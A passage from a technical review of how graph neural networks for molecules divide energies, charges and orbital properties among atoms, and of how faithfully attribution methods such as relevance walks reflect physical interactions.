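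More training data doesn't necessarily remove this freedom. A network could subtract 0.1 eV from every hydrogen attached to an oxygen and add 0.1 eV to the oxygen for each one, without changing any molecule's total energy. The oxygen in water would go up by 0.2 eV and the oxygen in methanol by 0.1 eV, while the oxygen in an ether would stay the same. More generally, a network can add any amount t(i,j) to atom i for each neighbour j, provided that t(j,i) = −t(i,j). Training on forces doesn't remove this freedom either, because forces are derivatives of the same total.

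In practice, the architecture and training procedure determine how a model divides a molecule's energy among its atoms. When Schütt and colleagues trained the same architecture on different subsets of QM9, the atomic energies stayed fairly similar, especially for SchNet. But the division differed between architectures. SchNet gave similar energies to atoms of the same element, while the Behler–Parrinello network spread them more widely, with separate peaks for carbon atoms in different surroundings. These peaks probably reflect the network's hand-designed descriptions of those surroundings.

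The team also used the atomic energies to rank six-membered carbon rings by stability. Six of SchNet's top ten had alkyne groups attached, which can extend the ring's system of shared electrons. The Behler–Parrinello network ranked rings with hydroxyl and amine groups higher, and these groups can donate electrons to the ring. The team gives a textbook explanation for each pattern. Chemical plausibility therefore seems to be a weak test, since two different rankings of the same rings passed it.

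### Charges learned from dipole moments

Dipoles constrain the latent charges more tightly than energies do, because the dipole formula includes the positions of the atoms. Water has a dipole of 1.85 debye, O–H bonds of 0.96 Å and an angle of 104.5° between them. If each hydrogen has charge q and the oxygen has −2q, the dipole is 2q × 0.96 Å × cos(52.25°), or about 1.17q in units of e·Å. One e·Å is 4.80 debye, so q must be about 0.33 e.

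Benzene's dipole, by contrast, is zero, which fits charges of +0.1 e on every hydrogen and −0.1 e on every carbon, but also +0.5 e and −0.5 e, or either set with the signs reversed. A network's charges for benzene therefore have to come from what it learned on other molecules, such as toluene. Most molecules lie between water and benzene. Ethanol, for example, has nine atoms, but the three components of the dipole and the requirement of neutrality give only four conditions, so its charges can change in five independent ways without affecting its dipole or total charge.

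Schütt and colleagues used the length of the dipole vector as the training target, which constrains the charges less than the full vector would. Reversing the sign of every charge in the dataset leaves all the lengths the same, so the data can't determine the overall sign. If positions are measured from the centre of mass, as is typical, adding 0.01 e per unit of atomic mass to every atom (0.12 e for carbon and 0.01 e for hydrogen) leaves every dipole unchanged, because the extra terms cancel. To rule this out, the network also has to make the charges add up to zero.

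Even so, the learned charges were more reproducible than the energies. They varied less between training subsets, and the two architectures agreed on them much more closely, especially for hydrogen and carbon. Because the architectures describe atoms so differently, this agreement is decent evidence that the dipoles constrain the charges.

The team then mapped the electrostatic potentials of these point charges, and the maps from the two networks looked very similar for six molecules. The team notes that part of the similarity comes from the calculation, because dividing each charge by distance smooths out differences between the charges. In methane, propane, benzene and toluene, the potential was positive near the hydrogens and negative near the carbons. In phloroglucinol, a benzene ring with three hydroxyl groups, it was negative near the oxygens. The team concluded that the maps were in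 "excellent agreement with basic chemical intuition".

That is a test of plausibility, and the overall sign in the maps can't have come from the training data. A comparison with B3LYP potentials would have been a stronger test, and easy for molecules this small. It might still have shown differences in molecules whose dipoles the network predicted perfectly. The team acknowledges that the charges capture only the part of the potential relevant to the dipole.

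The team also mapped what it calls local chemical potentials. It placed an extra carbon atom near a molecule as a probe, let it receive messages from the molecule without sending any back, and recorded the energy SchNet assigned to it at each point. The maps seemed to reflect bond saturation and different degrees of aromaticity. In *Learning representations of molecules and materials with atomistic neural networks*, Schütt, Tkatchenko and Müller (2018) did the same with a hydrogen probe near N-formylformamide. The probe's energy was lowest near the oxygens. Removing one of the molecule's hydrogens lowered the energy further at the vacant position and at a nearby oxygen.

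The second result is a more interesting test because it involves a change to the molecule, but these maps have no exact counterpart in DFT. The molecule's electrons would respond to a real hydrogen atom approaching, but the model's one-way messages rule out this response. The probe's energy is also not unique, because it is only one atom's share of the total. Schütt and colleagues say that the map visualises what the network has learned, not the molecule's actual potential.

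### Atomic energies compared with quantum-mechanical partitions

Checking learned atomic energies against quantum mechanics requires choosing how to divide a molecule's energy among its atoms. Kjeldal and Eriksen (2022), in *Decomposing Chemical Space*, compared three such partitions on QM7, a set of 7,165 molecules with up to seven heavy atoms. Energy density analysis (EDA) divides the energy according to which atom each basis function is centred on. The other two use Eriksen's method, which weights each orbital's contribution by its share on each atom. One, IBO/IAO, uses orbitals and weights designed to be stable when the basis set changes, while the other uses Mulliken weights.

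With the smaller basis set, one of the three partitions, EDA, gave every hydrogen a lower energy than a free hydrogen atom, while the two orbital methods, Mulliken-based and IBO/IAO, gave every hydrogen a higher one. Adding more spread-out functions to the basis set greatly changed the EDA and Mulliken-based energies but barely affected the IBO/IAO energies.

Kjeldal and Eriksen then trained PhysNet, a message-passing network, on total energies alone or on total and atomic energies together. PhysNet learned the IBO/IAO energies about equally well whichever basis set they were computed with. It learned the EDA energies computed with the smaller basis set, but learned almost nothing from those computed with the larger one. For small training sets, adding atomic energies of any kind made the predicted total energies less accurate, though most of the difference disappeared with more data.

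Kjeldal and Eriksen point out that a network trained only on total energies can end up with whichever atomic energies are easiest to fit. Such networks typically start from a fixed energy for each element, effectively obtained from a linear fit over the training set. These fixed energies usually account for more than 95% of the total, so much of an atom's latent energy reflects the composition of the dataset rather than the atom's surroundings.

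In *Transferability of Atom-Based Neural Networks*, Kjeldal and Eriksen (2024) tested whether atomic energies carry over to larger molecules. They trained a more recent network, NequIP, on QM7 and tested it on 3,553 molecules with 13 heavy atoms. They also trained it on 125,761 molecules from QM9 and tested it on 4,670 molecules with 17 heavy atoms. The table gives the average errors in total energy, in kcal/mol, for the version of NequIP with the most detailed angular information.

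| Training labels | QM7 to 13 heavy atoms | QM9 to 17 heavy atoms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total energies only | 5.70 | 1.36 |
| Total and IBO/IAO energies | 5.10 | 1.77 |
| Total and EDA energies | 4.60 | 2.28 |

With the larger training set, the network trained only on totals was the most accurate, and its atomic energies closely resembled those from EDA, except for sulfur. This resemblance alone does not show that the network had discovered the physical atomic energies, because those from IBO/IAO were quite different and formed clear bands for atoms in different surroundings. Kjeldal and Eriksen also expect the resemblance to EDA to hold only for basis sets without the spread-out functions. In a smaller comparison, the network ranked the oxygens of hydroxyl and carbonyl groups in the opposite order to both partitions.

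Kjeldal and Eriksen then tested whether the atomic energies themselves would transfer to larger molecules. For the models trained on IBO/IAO or EDA energies, they compared the predictions with energies from the same partition applied to the larger molecules. The model trained only on total energies had no such reference, so they trained another NequIP network on the larger molecules and compared the two networks atom by atom.

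They had also predicted where the errors would occur. A separate classifier, trained to identify which dataset an atom came from, most easily recognised atoms near the centre of the larger molecules. These atoms have the surroundings least like those in the training set. The IBO/IAO model trained on QM9 had small errors on average, with the largest around these central atoms. The EDA model showed the same pattern, but with larger errors in the centre. For the model trained only on totals, the differences were scattered throughout the molecule but largely cancelled in the sum, so the total energies were still accurate.

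Kjeldal and Eriksen conclude that atomic energies learned from total energies are "arbitrary variables" and can't support conclusions about local electronic structure. They compared networks trained on different datasets, whereas Schütt and colleagues found reproducible energies across networks trained on subsets of one dataset. Both results can hold, because a learned atomic energy can be stable when someone repeats the training and still depend on which other molecules were in the training set.

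### Pooling weights and the highest occupied orbital

Some properties, such as the energy needed to remove an electron, are not sums over atoms. This energy is 12.6 eV for water and 13.8 eV for carbon dioxide. For the two molecules together but far apart, it is 12.6 eV, because the electron comes from the water. Adding the two values would incorrectly give 26.4 eV, and averaging them would incorrectly give 13.2 eV.

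Chen, Kunkel and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-inspired machine learning of localized intensive properties*, use this example to motivate a weighted average. They predict the energy of the highest occupied molecular orbital (HOMO), the occupied orbital from which an electron is usually easiest to remove:

E(HOMO) = Σ wᵢ εᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1

Here εᵢ is a latent energy for atom i. If the HOMO lies on one part of the molecule, a network might reasonably assign most of the weight to that part. The weights can therefore be compared with each atom's share of the orbital, which the team calculated by summing the squared coefficients of the basis functions on that atom and dividing by the total for all atoms.

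The team built a dataset of 21,081 molecules by attaching 41 kinds of functional group to carbon chains. Some of these molecules have a HOMO that lies almost entirely on one atom, while others have one that spreads along the whole chain. The test set included 3,867 molecules with very spread-out HOMOs and 539 with very localised ones. The team correlated weights with orbital shares within each of these molecules, which avoids the problem with FragNet's averages over whole molecules.

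| Method | Source of the weights | Correlation with the orbital shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orbital weighted average | A second network, trained on HOMO energies and orbital shares | Close to 1 in all cases |
| Weighted average | A second network, trained on HOMO energies only | Moderate to high, especially for localised orbitals |
| Softmax | Calculated from the latent energies, trained on HOMO energies only | Weakest, especially for localised orbitals |

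The correlation for the orbital weighted average shows that a network can learn orbital shares when they are in its training data, but it is little evidence of what a network learns on its own. The plain weighted average is the relevant test of that, and its results are fairly impressive.

A baseline would help in judging these correlations. The HOMO of an organic molecule usually has little weight on the hydrogens, so merely distinguishing hydrogen from other elements produces a correlation. For example, a model could give equal weight to each of the six heavy atoms in a molecule and none to its six hydrogens. The correlation would then be 0.85 if the HOMO were spread evenly over five of the heavy atoms, 0.58 if it were spread evenly over three, and 0.30 if it lay on only one. For spread-out orbitals, nearly all of the weighted average's correlations were above 0.5, which could largely reflect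 this effect. The high correlations for localised orbitals are much harder to explain this way.

Different weights can also give the same HOMO energy. Suppose this energy is −6 eV and the orbital lies entirely on the first of two atoms. Latent energies of −6 and −9 eV with weights of 1 and 0 give the right answer, but so do −5 and −7 eV with equal weights. If message passing gives both atoms a latent energy of −6 eV, any weighted average is correct. The free weights tended towards the orbital shares, which is notable because the formula doesn't require it.

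The true orbital shares are not always the best weights. Chen and colleagues tested a model that used the exact shares from DFT, and in some cases the orbital weighted average was more accurate. They think small departures from the true shares can improve its energies. A network trained only to minimise its energy error may therefore do better with weights that differ from the physical ones.

*Modelling local and general quantum mechanical properties with attention-based pooling* (Buterez, Janet and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network can match this accuracy without any orbital data. The network replaces the weighted average with several layers of attention between the atoms. On OE62, a set of about 62,000 molecules from crystal structures, its average error in the HOMO energy was between 0.112 and 0.116 eV, depending on the settings, compared with 0.114 eV for the orbital weighted average.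 For the lowest unoccupied orbital, attention had a clearly lower error, 0.101 eV against 0.128 eV.

Buterez and colleagues evaluated their method by its accuracy and didn't compare its attention with the orbitals. Accurate HOMO energies alone don't show that a model represents where the HOMO is. Comparing attention with the orbitals would be harder to interpret than comparing the weights in Chen and colleagues' formula, which are each atom's share of the output. In Buterez and colleagues' model, the attention layers combine lists of numbers from all the atoms and a further small network turns the result into an energy, so an attention weight isn't an atom's share of the output.

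### Charges inferred from energies and forces

Recent work has returned to latent charges, this time in models that simulate the motion of atoms. Most such models add up energies that depend only on each atom's nearby surroundings, so they can miss the electrostatic forces between distant atoms. Latent Ewald summation (LES) adds a second energy term with a latent charge for each atom. For an isolated molecule, the total is

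E = E(local) + (C/2) Σ qᵢ qⱼ g(rᵢⱼ)/rᵢⱼ + C/(√(2π) σ) · Σ qᵢ²

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different atoms, C is 14.4 eV·Å/e² and g is a function that weakens the interaction at short distances. The last term is the energy of each charge with itself, where σ is the width of the smeared-out charge. For liquids and crystals, the program adds up the interactions with all the repeated copies of the simulated cell, using a method named after Ewald. The training data contain only energies and forces.

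*Learning charges and long-range interactions from energies and forces* (Kim, King and colleagues, 2024) reports that LES can infer physical partial charges, dipoles and quadrupoles, and that it is more accurate than methods that learn charges explicitly. *Long-range electrostatics for machine learning interatomic potentials is easier than we thought* (2025) argues that the charges are "physically meaningful" because they determine the electrostatic interactions and predict measurable quantities. It advises against training on DFT charges, partly because different partitioning schemes give different values.

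One of these measurable quantities is especially useful as a physical reference. The Born effective charge of an atom is the change in the dipole of the whole system when that atom moves, divided by the distance it moves. There is a value for every atom (strictly, a three-by-three table, because the movement and the dipole both have directions), yet no partition is needed. Along one direction, a model with latent charges gives

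Z*ᵢ = qᵢ + Σⱼ rⱼ ∂qⱼ/∂rᵢ

The second term in the Born effective charge accounts for the flow of charge between atoms as atom i moves. *Scalar machine learning of tensorial quantities* (2026) adds a further term for models that also give each atom its own dipole. In a molecule of two atoms with charges +q and −q at a distance r, the dipole is qr and the effective charge of the positive atom is q + r·dq/dr. If q is 0.30 e at 1 Å and falls by 0.10 e per Å as the bond stretches, the effective charge is 0.20 e. Comparing the latent charge itself with the Born effective charge would therefore be a mistake.

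The latent charges also need rescaling. In a material, the electrons respond quickly to a charge and weaken its interactions by a factor ε∞. LES learns the weakened interactions, so its charges are smaller by a factor of √ε∞. In water, where ε∞ is about 1.8, an ion with a charge of 1 e would ideally get a latent charge of about 0.75 e. The similar model described in *qNEP* (2026) therefore rescales its charges before computing the polarisation and the Born effective charges.

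Earlier LES studies found that a single rescaling of this kind reproduced Born effective charges well. Because the model was not trained on dipoles, this is good evidence that it has learned how the material's polarisation responds to atomic movements. It is weaker evidence for the charge on any particular atom, since two sets of latent charges that give the same dipole for every arrangement of the atoms also give the same Born effective charges.

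Ibrahim (2026), in *Exact periodic electrostatics for latent-charge machine-learning potentials*, worked out how far energies and forces determine the charges. Reversing the sign of every charge leaves the electrostatic energy unchanged, so in a neutral system the overall sign depends on the random starting values. Moving charge between neighbouring atoms mostly changes the energy at short range, where the local term can compensate. Rescaling all the charges changes the forces between distant parts of the system, but training cells about 1 nm across constrain those forces only weakly.

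Ibrahim tested latent charges on sodium chloride clusters with a total charge of +1 e. Some clusters had nine sodium and eight chlorine atoms, while others had lost one neutral sodium atom. He trained three models on the energies and forces of 2,000 structures. The average energy error was 1.44 meV per atom without charges, 0.58 with unconstrained latent charges and 0.42 with latent charges forced to add up to +1 e. Although the unconstrained model's energies were fairly accurate, its charges added up to about +0.2 e for the larger clusters and −0.8 e for the smaller ones. Each atom's charge depended only on its surroundings, so removing a sodium atom also removed about one unit of charge.

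Fixing the total charge didn't make the individual charges physical. Their correlation with Hirshfeld charges was 0.68, and some of that probably comes from telling sodium apart from chlorine. Some chlorine atoms had positive charges. The clusters' dipoles had a correlation of −0.98 with the dipoles from Hirshfeld charges, so they pointed in the opposite direction. The sign mattered, because reversing the uneven part of the charges while keeping the total at +1 e changed the electrostatic energy by 16 to 26 meV per atom, about 40 to 60 times the model's error. The model's accuracy therefore depended on these charges, even though the charge separation was backwards.

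Ibrahim argues that the sensible target is the total charge of a well-separated ion or molecule, with charge free to move within it. A comparison with quantum chemistry could likewise add up the latent charges over each molecule first. Even these totals may be wrong. In his simulations of liquid water, the latent charges of whole molecules fluctuated and dominated the screening of electric fields, whereas molecules in a conventional fixed-charge model are always neutral. However, models with and without the constraint learned the same latent charges for water, apart from an overall sign and scale.

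LES can also fail to find useful charges. *Generalization of Long-Range Machine Learning Potentials in Complex Chemical Spaces* (2025) reports that LES gave most atoms a charge of almost zero on ODAC25, a dataset without reference charges. One possible reason is that the electrostatic energy depends on products of charges. As Ibrahim notes, setting all charges to zero is therefore a stationary point of training, where small changes bring no immediate improvement. If the local term already fits the energies well, the charges may stay close to zero.

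Other recent authors are cautious about what the charges mean. *Simultaneous Learning of Static and Dynamic Charges* (2026) uses the term "pseudo charges" and presents their independence from any particular partition as an advantage. *Interpreting Latent Electrostatics in Charge-Aware Machine Learning Potentials for Battery Electrolytes* (2026) warns against equating latent charges with Bader or Hirshfeld charges. It adds that when a model forces the total charge to be zero, a change in one species' charges must be offset elsewhere. A correlation between two species' charges is therefore not evidence that charge has physically moved between them. The paper still treats the charges as useful if they vary reproducibly with independent measures of structure, which seems reasonable.

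### Training on the atomic quantities themselves

Training a model on physical values for atoms is a more direct way to get them. SchNet4AIM, a 2024 version of SchNet, predicts quantities that come from dividing the electron density into QTAIM cells, including atomic charges and the delocalisation index, which measures how many electrons two atoms share. Every atom then has a definite correct value, so a disagreement with the reference is a prediction error. The values still depend on the choice of partition, but the developers make that choice openly before training.

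Another option is to predict the electron density and apply the partition afterwards. Sunshine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2023), in *Chemical Properties from Graph Neural Network-Predicted Electron Densities*, trained a SchNet-based network on DFT densities for 32,794 structures of molecules on catalyst surfaces. For 100 test structures with new molecules and surfaces, the error in the density was 2.54%, compared with 8.30% for adding up the densities of free atoms. They then computed Bader charges, a common type of QTAIM charge, from the predicted densities. The errors in these charges were about a tenth of those from the free-atom densities, although networks trained directly on charges have been considerably more accurate.

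An advantage of predicting the density is that researchers can apply several partitions to the same prediction and check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of partition. However, the resulting charges are calculated from the network's output, so they describe the predicted molecule but don't explain why the network predicted that density. The same applies when researchers use one network's charges to interpret another model's predictions of, say, solubility.

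Kjeldal and Eriksen's models trained on IBO/IAO energies avoid this gap, because the atomic energies have a physical definition and add up to the predicted total. Chen and colleagues' orbital weighted average does something similar for the HOMO. These designs can reduce accuracy, with an error of 1.77 kcal/mol instead of 1.36 for molecules with 17 heavy atoms, or improve it, as the orbital shares did for HOMO energies. They still don't show how the network arrives at each atom's value, and it could be using a shortcut to do so.

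## Learned interactions compared with physical laws

Like an atom's share of the energy, the interaction between two atoms inside a molecule has no single agreed value, but physics constrains how interactions behave. The force between two charges falls as 1/r² with the distance r between them, the force between two permanent dipoles as 1/r⁴, and the London dispersion force, a weak attraction between all atoms, as 1/r⁷. The total energy of two molecules far apart is the sum of their separate energies, although HOMO energies do not add in this way. The interaction between two atoms also usually depends on other atoms nearby.

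Researchers can check whether the interactions a network has learned follow a physical law. This requires an explanation that scores pairs and larger groups of atoms, because a single atom's score doesn't show whether the atom matters alone or together with its neighbours.

### Relevant walks

*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, a method that scores walks through the molecule. A walk lists the atom where a piece of information starts and the atom where it is after each round of message passing. With three rounds, a walk has four entries, and it may stay at one atom or return to it.

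The method starts from the prediction and works backwards using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Each number k in a layer has a score R(k), which LRP divides among the numbers j in the layer below according to their contributions z(j,k):

R(j) = Σₖ [z(j,k) / Σⱼ z(j,k)] · R(k)

Ordinary LRP sums over all k, so it doesn't preserve the route through the atoms. GNN-LRP sums only over the numbers belonging to one atom at a time, so it keeps a separate score for every sequence of atoms.

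Take a chain of three atoms, A–B–C, that start with the numbers 4, 2 and 1. In each of two rounds, every atom adds half of each neighbour's number to its own, and the prediction is the sum of the final numbers, 19.5. The walk A→B→C scores 4 × ½ × ½ = 1, and A→A→B scores 4 × 1 × ½ = 2. The scores of all the walks add up as follows:

| Atoms visited | Total score |
| --- | --- |
| One atom only | 7.00 |
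| A and B | 7.50 |
| B and C | 3.75 |
| A, B and C | 1.25 |

These totals are the one-, two- and three-body terms. The walk A→B→A has three entries but only two atoms, so it counts as two-body. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes the same rule for expansions of the energy, where a term that repeats an atom has a lower body order.

In this example, running the network on A and B together, without any other atoms, and subtracting the results for each atom by itself also gives 13.5 − 4 − 2 = 7.5. In a real network the two methods usually give different results, because the walk scores come from a run with all the atoms present. The walk scores add up exactly to the prediction only for certain kinds of network.

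The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a molecule of 42 atoms that all exchange messages directly, three layers give 42⁴, or about 3.1 million, walks. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster way to calculate the total score for a chosen group of atoms. The algorithm adds up the scores within the group at each layer instead of following every walk, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

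Schnake and colleagues tested the walk scores on SchNet by removing atoms, starting with those that should matter least. The predicted energy changed on average by 68% as much as it did when atoms were removed in random order, but scores for single atoms did equally well. For the dipole moment, the change was 43% of the random-order change with walks and 66% with single atoms. Walks seem to add useful information about the model for some properties, though not much for the energy in this test.

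### Elements and interaction range

Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, used walks to test four chemical principles:

- The strength of an interaction depends on the elements and on the property.
- Intensive properties, which are not sums over parts of the molecule, need a longer interaction range than extensive ones, which are.
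- Interactions weaken with distance according to a power law.
- The strength of an interaction between two atoms depends on other atoms nearby.

For the first two principles, the team trained three-layer versions of SchNet and PaiNN on QM9. PaiNN is a similar network that also gives each atom vectors, which rotate with the molecule. They converted the walk scores into shares that add up to 1. They then measured the interaction between two atoms by combining all the walks that pass through both, including those that also pass through other atoms.

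Interactions in both networks depended on the elements, but in different ways. For bonded atoms in the energy models, nitrogen–nitrogen interactions were the strongest in SchNet and the weakest in PaiNN. Esders and colleagues say they can't tell which is more accurate. The two explanations contradict each other, but both satisfy the general law that interactions depend on the elements, so that law can't be used to decide between them.

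The second principle gives a more precise prediction. The team defined a walk's size as the diameter of the smallest sphere containing its atoms, and the interaction range as the size of the largest walk with a share above 0.001.

| Property | Range in SchNet (Å) | Range in PaiNN (Å) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomisation energy | 4.14 | 3.88 |
| Dipole moment | 6.34 | 4.18 |
| HOMO energy | 7.04 | 6.97 |
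| LUMO energy | 7.01 | 6.96 |

The orbital energies have a much longer range than the atomisation energy in both networks, as expected. A second measure of range, which uses no threshold, gives the same result. The team classes the dipole moment as intensive, but suggests that PaiNN treats it as extensive by predicting a local charge for each atom. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the dipole moment less informative, because either a long or a short range would have fitted the principle.

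### Decay with distance

To test the power law, the team trained five versions of PaiNN, with one to five layers, on energies and forces for about 85,000 shapes of Ac-Ala3-NHMe, a 42-atom peptide. In each version, atoms farther apart than a cutoff distance exchange no messages directly. The team chose the cutoffs so that the number of layers times the cutoff was always 15 Å.

None of the five networks followed a power law. In the one-layer network, the interaction strength stopped falling after about 5 Å. In the others it kept falling, but an exponential curve fitted better than a power law, and the decay was faster with each added layer. The difference matters most at long range. A strength proportional to 1/r⁶ falls by a factor of 64 between 5 and 10 Å and by another factor of 64 between 10 and 20 Å. An exponential that matches the first drop falls by a factor of about 4,000 over the second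 interval.

Esders and colleagues attribute the exponential decay to the architecture. Atoms further apart than the cutoff can influence each other only through intermediate atoms, and the number of walks connecting them falls exponentially with distance. Most networks also multiply each message by a smooth function, typically ½[cos(πr/c) + 1], which reaches zero at the cutoff c. With three layers and a cutoff of 5 Å, information travels 14 Å in three steps of about 4.7 Å. Each step multiplies the message by about 0.011, so three steps reduce it to roughly a millionth.

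The team then gave a three-layer network a cutoff of 15 Å, longer than the whole molecule. The interaction strength still fell steadily with distance when the network used the cosine function, but without it the strength fell and then rose at longer distances. The steady decay therefore came from the cosine function and not from the training data.

Comparing each network with an untrained copy would show how general this is. If both have the same decay curve, the curve is no evidence that the network has learned any physics, and only the difference between the two curves would need a physical explanation. Esders and colleagues made this comparison for the interaction range. Training lengthened the range in all five networks, even in the one-layer network, whose range was probably too long to begin with. For that network, only the measure without a threshold could show the increase. Training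 on energies and forces therefore seems to lengthen the range, while the decay seems to come from the architecture.

It is also unclear whether walk scores should follow a power law. The textbook laws describe forces between well-separated charges or molecules, whereas the scores are shares of a prediction and include walks through other atoms. A cleaner test would move one atom slightly and measure the change in the force on another. DFT and the network both give a definite value for this change, so comparing them requires no partition or attribution method.

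### Stability in simulation

Interatomic potentials such as these networks are mainly useful for molecular dynamics, which repeatedly calculates the forces on the atoms and moves them a tiny step. Esders and colleagues ran 30 simulations with each network, three from each of ten starting shapes. Each run covered one nanosecond at 500 K in two million steps. A run counted as a failure if the energy left the range from −200 to 200 kcal/mol, which usually meant that an atom had broken off.

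For the fourth principle, the team also measured how much interaction strength varies between pairs of atoms at the same distance. The table gives this spread in powers of ten, so a spread of 1 means the strongest interaction is ten times as strong as one near the bottom of the range. The force errors are root-mean-square values in kcal/mol/Å.

| Layers | Cutoff (Å) | Force error | Interaction strength with distance | Spread | Failed runs out of 30 |
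| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | Levels off | 0.70 | 22 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.25 | Keeps falling | 0.54 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.14 | Keeps falling | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.27 | Keeps falling | 1.00 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.33 | Keeps falling | 1.70 | 11 |
| 3, with cosine function | 15 | 0.16 | Keeps falling | – | 1 |
| 3, without cosine function | 15 | 0.16 | Falls, then rises | – | 24 |

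The first five networks had energy errors between 0.11 and 0.41 kcal/mol, well below the usual target of 1 kcal/mol. Yet the one-layer network failed 22 times, while the two-layer network, with the same force error, never failed. The two networks with a 15 Å cutoff and three layers also had nearly equal force errors, but one failed once and the other 24 times. These differences are too large to be chance variation between runs.

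Esders and colleagues conclude that models that deviate too far from physical principles produce unstable simulations. The results support a rough version of this, since 46 of 60 runs failed in the two networks whose interactions level off or rise with distance, compared with 16 of 150 in the other five. But the two- and three-layer networks were perfectly stable even though they broke the power law, so stability doesn't require following the exact law, at least for this molecule over one nanosecond.

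The five-layer network is a weaker case. Its interaction strength kept falling with distance, so the team attributes its failures to the large spread in that strength, which exceeded four orders of magnitude for some pairs less than 8 Å apart. But no physical law sets how large the spread should be, and the one-layer network had a smaller spread than the stable three-layer network yet failed more often. The spread also combines pairs of different elements, so part of it may come from differences between elements rather than from neighbouring atoms. A simpler explanation for the failures is that the five-layer network had the largest energy and force errors.

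The comparison also includes only seven networks, all versions of PaiNN trained on the same molecule. The 30 runs repeat the simulation but not the training, so they don't show how much the results would vary between networks with the same settings. The team deliberately chose some unreasonable settings to illustrate the method. Someone who knew that cutoffs of around 5 Å usually work well could have predicted some of the failures without an explanation of the networks.

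Still, simulation stability is valuable evidence because the networks were trained on energies and forces, and neither the walk scores nor the physical laws were fitted to the simulation results. Scores unrelated to how the networks work would be unlikely to identify the unstable networks. A stronger test would be to train many networks with the same settings from different random starting values, keep those with similar errors, and, before running any simulations, use the walk scores to predict which will fail.

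### Two-body and three-body terms

The number of atoms that take part in an interaction is hard to use as a physical reference because it depends on how one divides the energy. In *Resolving the Body-Order Paradox of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Chong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculated DFT energies for clusters of eight hydrogen atoms and every smaller cluster within them. The average two-atom term was negative, and the three-atom term was positive and larger in magnitude. The terms continued to alternate in sign and grow in magnitude through the eight-atom term. A much more accurate method gave a similar pattern.

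Chong and colleagues then trained three kinds of network on the full clusters. All three had energy errors below 0.025 eV per atom, but their energy terms differed from DFT's and from each other's. In one network, MACE, the terms were small for groups of more than four atoms, while in another, PET, they oscillated without converging. Accurate total energies therefore don't determine the individual terms. Calculating the terms also requires predictions for small isolated clusters, which were mostly absent from the training data.

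Walk scores avoid that problem because they come from the complete system. Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, used them to explain coarse-grained models, which replace groups of atoms with single beads to speed up simulations. In their models of liquid methane and water, each molecule is one bead. The team trained PaiNN and SO3Net, which represents directions in more detail than PaiNN does, on forces from classical simulations, so the physical reference is classical rather than quantum mechanics. The classical water model has only pairwise forces between the atoms of different molecules. Three-body terms can still arise between the beads because the effects of the missing hydrogens are averaged.

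The two-body scores showed strong repulsion at short distances in both liquids. For water, they also showed an attraction near the typical distance between neighbouring molecules. They fell to zero at the cutoff, but Bonneau and colleagues acknowledge that the cosine function enforces this. The three-body scores were close to zero for methane and much larger for water, and both networks gave similar patterns.

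The team checked this difference by fitting a model with only pair interactions to the distances between molecules. The model reproduced the structure of methane but not the angles between neighbouring water molecules. This is good evidence for the three-body scores because it confirms, without any attribution method, that modelling water at this resolution requires more than pair interactions. It doesn't confirm the details, such as the team's suggestion that the three-body terms represent hydrogen bonding. The strongest stabilising scores came from nearly equilateral triangles of molecules, which the team links to extra molecules inside water's tetrahedral arrangement.

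The scores also showed that a few three-body terms in PaiNN's methane model were attractive at about 3.15 Å, where repulsion should dominate. The simulations were still stable and looked right despite this small error in the physics, because such arrangements were very rare in the training data and the two-body repulsion was about ten times as strong.

In *Many-body interactions and deep neural network potentials for water*, Zhai, Rashmi and colleagues (2024) used MB-pol, a model of water with explicit many-body terms, as a more direct reference. They trained networks on MB-pol and found limits in the networks' accuracy and in how well they transferred to other water systems.

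### Interactions in a protein

Bonneau and colleagues also explained a model of NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids, that represents each amino acid as one bead. In the folded state, the stabilising two-body scores were mostly for contacts within the protein's helix and sheets. This is a fairly weak test, because nearby beads exchange stronger messages in any such network. The signs of the scores are more informative. For example, the model scored a contact between valine, which avoids water, and the charged amino acid glutamate as destabilising. Martini 3, a widely used coarse-grained model, also treats these side chains as repelling each other.

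The walk scores also distinguished two folding routes that earlier simulations had found. In one, the helix and one pair of strands form first, and in the other, a different pair of strands forms first. The hand-written part of the model already includes bonds, angles and short-range repulsion, so the scores measure only what the network adds.

Finally, the team changed the identity of single beads. Replacing isoleucine 4 with asparagine, which is about the same size but polar, weakened its contacts with water-avoiding amino acids in neighbouring strands. Replacing leucine 30 with the larger phenylalanine destabilised the whole helix and some contacts that didn't involve the changed bead. Laboratory experiments have shown that both positions help stabilise the folded protein, but the team compared only the direction of the effects. To test the model's physics, one could calculate how much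 several mutations change folding stability in the model and compare the results with measured changes. Checking whether the walk scores predict the calculated changes would test the explanation.

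## Controlled experiments on whether explanations are faithful

In most of the comparisons so far, nobody knew for certain what the model had learned, so a mismatch between its explanations and the quantum-chemical calculations had several possible causes. Controlled experiments can rule out some of them. Researchers can generate the labels from a rule they chose, change a molecule and run the model again, or randomize the model's parameters and check whether its explanations change.

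### Invented binding rules

McCloskey and colleagues invented 16 rules for whether a molecule binds to an imaginary protein. Each rule combines up to four of ten functional groups using "and", "or" and "no", as in "naphthalene and no primary amine". They used the rules to label molecules from ZINC, a database of compounds for sale, and balanced the data to keep the networks from succeeding with only part of a rule. For a rule about groups A and B, the dataset has 1,200 molecules with both groups, 1,200 with only A, 1,200 with only B and 1,200 with neither.

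They trained two graph networks on each rule, one with graph convolutions and one with Gilmer and colleagues' message passing, and used integrated gradients to score the atoms. Both networks classified unseen molecules almost perfectly. Their attribution AUC was high for rules about a single group, but often much lower for rules that combined groups.

| Rule | Attribution AUC, graph convolution | Attribution AUC, message passing |
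| --- | --- | --- |
| Phenyl | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.89 | 0.77 |
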